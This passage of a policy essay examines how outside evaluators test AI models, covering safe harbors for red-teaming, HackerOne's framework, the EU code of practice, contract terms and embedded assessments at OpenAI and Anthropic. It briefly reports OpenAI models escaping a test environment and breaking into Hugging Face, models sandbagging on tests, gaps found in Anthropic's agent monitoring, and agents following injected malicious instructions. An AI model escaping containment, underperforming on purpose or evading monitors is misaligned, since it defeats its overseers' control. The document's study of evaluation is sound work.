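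### Researcher access programs

A developer might reply that anyone who wants permission can apply for it. Researcher access programs let selected outsiders test a model, often with free credits or deeper access. Outside testers apply to join OpenAI's network and work when the company commissions them, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI program for safety and misuse research.

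Longpre and colleagues object that such programs let a company choose its own evaluators. They found that programs often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a co-author added that less prominent researchers also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

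Terms of service may deter some researchers even though many academic papers on jailbreaks have been published. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess. Thousands of researchers without such connections may be unwilling to break the terms.

Laboratories that need a private model's weights or a version without safeguards still need an access program, because a safe harbor provides neither. A group that tests a public chatbot needs only an assurance that the developer won't punish it, but an access program gives that assurance only to people the developer picks.

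### Deciding who is a good-faith tester

Someone who wants instructions for a bomb can claim to be a researcher. The legal part of a safe harbor handles this fairly well because its protection depends on conduct, so nobody has to judge the claim in advance. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can ask whether the person reported the flaw, kept the details confidential and avoided harm. Someone who used the instructions would fail that test. A safe harbor also does not oblige the chatbot to answer. The developer can keep every filter on and still promise not to punish people for testing them.

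The technical part is harder because a developer often has to decide whether to suspend an account while knowing very little about the user. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions, which a developer could combine.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that trusted outside bodies approve testers beforehand. A university or nonprofit would receive its own API keys from the developer, give access to researchers it trusted, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The paper suggests starting with the National AI Research Resource, an American program through which companies already donate computing credits to researchers. It acknowledges that a developer could undermine the arrangement by accepting only a few partners or excluding its critics.

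The other option is to let developers suspend accounts as usual but give researchers an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. To make appeals easier to judge, the paper sketches a registration form where researchers would list their names, institution, API key, timetable and the banned topics they meant to explore. When the developer's systems flagged an account, its staff would look for a matching form, and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations fitted the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A developer that still had concerns could suspend the account but would have to explain its reasons to the institution. The appeal might take 30 days.

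Registration would exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to help. Southen had no research institution behind him, and neither do many parents and reporters. Registration also gives the developer advance notice. A developer that knows which API key will send self-harm prompts, and in which month, can prepare for the test or treat that account differently. University approval reveals less, because the university can keep the research plan private, but the developer can still recognize the university's keys.

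Klyman and colleagues argue that safety testing adds no risk, since foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That seems too strong for the technical safe harbor. If a developer leaves an account open while it checks the owner's explanation, a dishonest owner has more time to misuse it. Longpre and colleagues are more cautious and call for empirical work on the trade-off.

Good faith is also a vague standard that companies can define narrowly. Longpre and colleagues keep the Justice Department's condition that research avoid harm to individuals or the public, but extend its definition of good-faith research from security flaws to any unwanted behavior. IBM's (2025) security research policy also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM itself. A critical report can damage a company's reputation, so a hostile reading of that clause would exclude the research that most needs protection.

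Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, expects security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One failing transcript is enough to prove that, so a rule written for software flaws may not protect the group for running the rest of its 1,000 prompts.

### HackerOne's framework

In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. No major developer offered comprehensive protection by February 2025, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by six of the researchers who proposed the safe harbor. Klyman and colleagues had already reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government compelled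 them.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them over authorized work. It covers research on subjects including unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy on security research does not necessarily apply to all AI research, and the framework is meant to fill that gap.

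HackerOne's guide for companies addresses the complaint about sole discretion by recommending that a company that adopts a safe harbor not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the company and the tester disagree, the guide recommends that they look to common practice in security research. That standard works better for conventional software than for AI safety, where researchers still disagree about whether to notify a developer before publishing.

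The framework doesn't protect bad-faith work such as extortion. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so if a chatbot runs on another company's model, the model's owner can still object. Adopting the framework doesn't change the scope of a company's testing program. If the program lists the company's API but not its chatbot for teenagers, the framework doesn't protect a rating of that chatbot. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention a commitment to keep accounts open, so the framework offers the legal part of a safe harbor more clearly than the technical part.

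Companies can withdraw voluntary promises. OpenAI, which extended its safe harbor in January 2024, now forbids "unsolicited safety testing". HackerOne has made withdrawal somewhat harder. Once a company turns on the AI safe harbor, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, and the company may not remove protection from research that has already qualified for it. A tester who plans repeated ratings over several years would still have to check before each round that the promise still applied.

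HackerOne named no adopters when it announced its AI safe harbor framework. The announcement mentions Anthropic only in a list of HackerOne's customers, and customers have to opt in to the safe harbor. Those that opt in get a badge on their HackerOne page, so a tester can check whether a particular developer has adopted it.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, carries more weight because developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its protection for evaluators is in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. That chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its lead drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

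Signatories must monitor these models after release, which includes giving outside evaluators free access. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market, along with its chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer does not have to give this access for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model. Signatories must publish the criteria they use to judge applications for access.

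Giving outsiders a model with few safeguards carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack, or leak what it had learned about a developer's defenses. They expect developers can manage these risks by routing access through a controlled interface, recording what evaluators do, and issuing accounts that expire automatically. The code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators with "adequate" access, but does not specify how much access that means. Charnock and colleagues make a similar complaint about its call for "appropriate" access in outside evaluations.

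Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce the risks the chapter covers. They may not train models on evaluators' prompts or the answers to them without express permission. This rule helps people who keep hidden test sets by preventing developers from tuning their models to the questions.

The code forbids "any legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the findings, which covers both lawsuits and suspended accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must meet five conditions:

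- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly permitted it.
- They do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and they delete any they come across as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately put public safety or security at serious risk through the access they receive.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or other businesses. Disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
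- They follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

These conditions are more specific than a general demand for good faith, and the code does not let the developer alone decide whether an evaluator has met them. Under the disclosure procedure, a developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The code doesn't specify who decides whether a case is exceptional, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree over an embarrassing result.

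An uninvited group probably can't rely on these protections. The ban on retaliation appears in a passage about evaluators whom the developer has selected from applicants, and is most naturally read as protecting only them. If so, OpenAI can follow the code and still forbid unsolicited testing. A self-harm rating would also fit the chapter poorly. The chapter deals with systemic risks, which its drafters describe as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a much weaker chatbot can give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions.

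The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXSI, signed only the safety and security chapter, which protects evaluators. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. Of the five developers in the self-harm rating, only Meta has not accepted the ban on retaliation.

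Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign, or later withdraws, must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance in another way. The Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2, 2026, and include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a company breached the code by closing an evaluator's account, the evaluator would have to persuade the Commission to use these powers.

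### Bills in the United States

The main American bills on advanced AI concentrate on government oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, as saying that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work, but it does not mention a safe harbor for people who test without an invitation.

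Other proposals protect different people. A draft of the Great American AI Act would protect whistleblowing employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California, SB 813 would have set up panels to test AI systems and given legal protection to companies that volunteered for testing, rather than to the testers. The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom, the nonprofit that backed it, planned to bring back a revised version the next year, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported.

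The closest federal model is section 9 of the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create a safe harbor for research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues think it probably excludes services that sell access to AI models, and they have asked Congress to add a safe harbor for research on those services. They also want the Defense Department's AI bug bounties to cover unsafe behavior as well as security flaws. A statute would bind developers that refuse to offer a safe harbor voluntarily, and a company could not withdraw the protection by editing its terms. But a law that only blocked lawsuits would still let a developer end a test by closing the tester's account.

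## Access by agreement and the conditions developers attach

A safe harbor protects people who test the public product. Developers grant deeper access under contracts that also govern what the evaluator may publish. Some of these contracts require the developer's written approval for every publication, while others let the evaluator publish its conclusions freely and restrict only confidential details.

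### What the evaluator gains and gives up

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, before the release of GPT-5, outside testers got early versions of the model, some of OpenAI's own test results and, where they needed it, a setting under which the company kept none of their data. Testers of cybersecurity and biological risks used the model with and without its safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's chain of thought. A model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and this is sometimes apparent only from its reasoning.

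Some outsiders review a developer's methods instead of testing the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to behave as dangerously as possible to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few outside groups could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response and published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others.

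Embedded evaluators can examine how a company works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company. METR found flaws that nobody could have found by sending prompts to the public chatbot. It was fairly easy to change a setting so that an agent's activity no longer registered as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a bug had left some agents' work unmonitored.

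Deeper access also lets evaluators start earlier. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

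Even the self-harm rating, which needs only ordinary accounts, could benefit from access by agreement. If testers found a failure before release, the developer might fix it before any teenager encountered it.

In return for access, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and some can't discuss the work with their colleagues. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which developer they are working with, and they use a codename. Because the developer supplies the model, it also chooses which version the evaluator tests.

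### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Some call the tester the "Supplier" and one refers to a "Researcher". Their publication terms differ, so they probably come from different contracts.

Under the Supplier terms, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, products or technology that the tester learns through the work, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the tester can show it already had, or that someone else rightfully supplied without restriction. A table of scores that the tester compiled is therefore confidential by default. Because the contract terms are also confidential, a tester bound by them can't fully explain to readers what it had to leave out.

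The tester may still use its work for research, academic publication and teaching, but only if the use is noncommercial and discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. OpenAI must also review the text and approve it in writing before publication. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond and does not limit its reasons for refusing.

Releasing the model relaxes these terms only slightly. The clause on publications treats a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, so if a tester waits for the launch, the model's answers may no longer count as confidential information about a non-public model. But the clause applies to each version and snapshot separately, and outside testers often receive early snapshots. If OpenAI trains the model further before launch, the public may never get the version they tested,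 in which case the results from that version remain confidential. Even when the public has exactly the same version, the tester still needs written approval.

The Researcher terms are less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and a noncommercial research publication may include findings from a generally available version without OpenAI's approval.

| What the tester wants to publish | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
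|---|---|---|
| Noncommercial research on a released version | Needs written approval | Needs no approval |
| Noncommercial research on a version never released | Needs written approval and permission to disclose confidential information | Needs written approval for two years, and longer for trade secrets |
| A commercial report | Falls outside the tester's right to publish | Gets no special exemption from confidentiality |

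Suppose the group behind the self-harm rating accepts an early version of ChatGPT under the Supplier terms, and the model mishandles 80 of the group's 1,000 prompts. The group could not publish that number unless OpenAI agreed. If the group also wanted to rate the public product, it would be wise to test that product before accepting the early version and keep dated records, because the Supplier terms exempt information the tester already had.

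OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both purposes are reasonable, because answers from a model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, and outsiders can't easily correct a mistaken report about a model they can't use. The company points to several reports that appeared after its review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

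In METR's case, OpenAI seems to have made little use of its power. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. But one published report can't show how OpenAI treats unwelcome findings in general. If OpenAI refused to approve a report, the confidentiality terms could also stop the tester from telling anyone.

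### The terms evaluators want

In its September 2026 principles for outside assessors, OpenAI described a softer approach that let developers request redactions. The company wanted assessors to be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. One of its four areas for review was the safety case, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. According to Constantin, assessors would check whether the evidence supported the argument, whether staff had followed its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. Another area was whether a model's safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, which assessors would test with grey-box access.

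The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to December 4, 2025. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard comes with a checklist so that readers can compare the conditions behind different reports. Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, were early adopters.

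The forum went further in an open letter of September 18, 2026. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluation groups. It asks for at least five things:

- Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
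- Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators may describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and may speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

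The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. It would also make the redaction process "time-limited", but it gives no number of days and doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the developer's review or to the redactions themselves. Intellectual property is the loosest category, since a company could try to describe almost any internal document that way. An evaluator negotiating a contract would want a narrower definition of intellectual property, a deadline in days, and someone outside the company to settle disputes.

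Charnock and colleagues recommend similar terms and add some practical ones. A developer that refused an evaluator's request for access would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. A senior employee at the developer would be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board.

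Developers also have reasons for caution. An evaluator working inside the company may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or evidence of wrongdoing that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, and temporarily barring them from certain jobs afterwards. These precautions make companies more willing to grant access, but close supervision may discourage employees from speaking candidly.

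### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman each promised to embed outside evaluators. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, who worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

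Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasized that Anthropic could still require redactions. Both are correct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shows how much the right to redact matters. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a far broader category than the list in the forum's letter. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material.

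METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who know that evidence is missing can lower their confidence accordingly, but they have to trust METR's interpretation because they can't check it.

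### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer, investigating the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

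In the new pilot, METR is to look for misaligned behavior (behavior that goes against the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and read training, test and monitoring records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as agreeing that METR would set its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access. The two organizations had also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

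Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, has a different role. It will use its own software to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work for OpenAI, and that seems a fair description. The work may well make models safer, but a parent or regulator should not treat it as an independent assessment.

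The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are easier to compare with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, including AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
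| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact non-public information | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | One report; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
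| Right to describe its own limits | May disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | May explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | May disclose access requests, refusals and redactions that affected its conclusions |

The last row is a clear improvement on the Supplier terms, which made the contract confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the rights in that row "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. They discourage unreasonable restrictions, because a company that refuses a request knows the refusal may appear in the report.

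Apollo Research also accepted an unusual condition. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo Research would need records showing the gap or a statement from OpenAI confirming it before publishing that. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. If that happens, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

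Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its access includes at least one such model. Those findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board in the unredacted version of the report. Transluce raises disputes over access or redactions first with its contact at OpenAI, then with OpenAI's executives and the committee, but it can also go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation decides these disputes.

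### The complaint about employee-like access

Altman promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who considered the pilot much narrower than that. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider has missed.

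Some assessors have said their access was limited. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research said the terms of its pilot with OpenAI did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can secretly act against users.

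OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for testing key safety claims. OpenAI could also fairly object that a company's Slack contains private messages and customer information that aren't needed to study training data.

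This is a reasonable defense of a first pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge. Employees don't normally need permission to hear what a colleague wants to tell them. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen capable groups, but concluded that the pilot fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The narrower access may still be enough for some of the questions. Transluce, for example, can judge a set of internal tests without reading Slack. Apollo Research has taken on a broader question, so the limits on its access matter more.

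### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

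The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while trying to tell an evaluator something important. Even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. An approved list of contacts could reassure the people on it, who would know the company had authorized them to talk, but it wouldn't help an employee who notices a problem and isn't on the list. To help that employee, a contract could specify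 what staff may tell the evaluator and bar the company from punishing them for it.

### How choosing and paying the evaluator can bias results

Developers that choose their own evaluators can avoid strict ones. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its report, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI offers all its evaluators payment or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an evaluator can still worry that the company won't invite it back.

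An evaluator that refuses payment may still need the developer's help. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs. METR relies on donations, but developers have given it access and free use of their models. Such help can be worth a lot. Charnock and colleagues report that in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the AI-assisted analysis alone used about $400,000 of credits.

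Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provide strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can distort the findings. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this system in a randomized trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

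The trial covered 473 plants over two years. Roughly half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The reform made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varies among plants).

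The reform combined random assignment, central payment, checks and bonuses, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. AI evaluators also work under different conditions from Gujarat's auditors, who sent their reports to a regulator. METR and Transluce publish theirs under their own names and would lose credibility if others exposed a false result. But an outsider can't repeat a test on a model that only the developer holds, while anyone with the right instruments can measure a chimney again. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so losing access to one company would hurt an evaluator more than losing one factory hurt an auditor.

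Evaluators who get access by agreement can still publish critical reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and found that its section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the small sample and the framing of a survey on how people used the company's models. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later, so the criticism did not end the relationship. This single case doesn't rule out pressure on other evaluators, especially smaller ones that a company could easily replace.

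### Criticism of AEF-1

The forum's standard is meant to reveal such conflicts of interest, but Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that it misses many of them. Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left the company last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or has an offer to join. Scientific journals commonly ask about past ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

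He notes that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He also notes that a coauthor of Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, had previously consulted for OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify the firm. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI has another connection to Goodfire, having reportedly considered buying it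 for more than $5 billion.

Defenders of AEF-1 can reply that it sets minimum conditions, and that its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts covers more than the questions on its checklist. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own report, so a careful reader could have learned about them. The field is also small, and many of the people who understand how companies train advanced models have worked for one of those companies. Excluding them for several years would leave few experts to do the assessments.

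The shortage of experts is a good argument against banning everyone with past ties, but not against asking about those ties. Adding questions about the last four years of employment and consulting, and about pending job offers, would take almost no effort. Disclosure would not address the risk of losing future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises. Every evaluator that hopes to return has that conflict, so readers would learn little from a checklist answer about it.

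### Proposals for independent funding and assignment

A more ambitious remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay fees into the system, much as auditors in Gujarat's reformed system were paid from a central pool. Tech Policy Press published a simpler proposal, in which the leading AI companies would pay into a common fund for assessments. The fund would weaken the link between any one company and its evaluator, but the industry would still pay for its own assessments.

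Anthropic has so far chosen a direct partnership. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. It also acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. The forum's letter would disqualify Accenture if it had other significant commercial business with Anthropic.

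Neutral assignment has drawbacks too. A clearinghouse might send auditors who lack the right expertise, and a company may share less with people it didn't choose. An opt-in scheme leaves out any developer that declines to join. A developer that joined would still hold the model and the records, so the auditor would need an enforceable right to see them and to publish its findings.

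## Testing and rating without the developer's agreement

An evaluator that signs no agreement with a developer can publish without anyone's approval, but it can use only what any customer can buy or download. In 2025 and 2026, a US government institute tested Chinese models on these terms, two nonprofits tested popular chatbots, and a third nonprofit graded the developers.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

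CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests American models with their developers' cooperation. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights, so CAISI can download these models and run them on its own servers without asking the developers.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

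CAISI's announcement includes no reply from DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compared its results with the company's own claims. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind the best. Two of the benchmarks CAISI used had non-public questions. CAISI had also committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

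A developer with a poor score will suspect that the tester set the model up badly. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence that the setup was sound for tasks in which the model works as an agent, where the score also depends on the tools and computing budget the tester supplies. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one public coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons.

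CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics questions without the prompt recommended by Z.ai, another Chinese developer. CAISI found the prompt on the model's public page, so it did not need the company's help. It also warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on safety. CAISI ran its safety tests on the American models with the filters that the public gets, and on GLM-5.2 with no added filters. That comparison is fair for a business that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it may mislead someone who uses the model through Z.ai.

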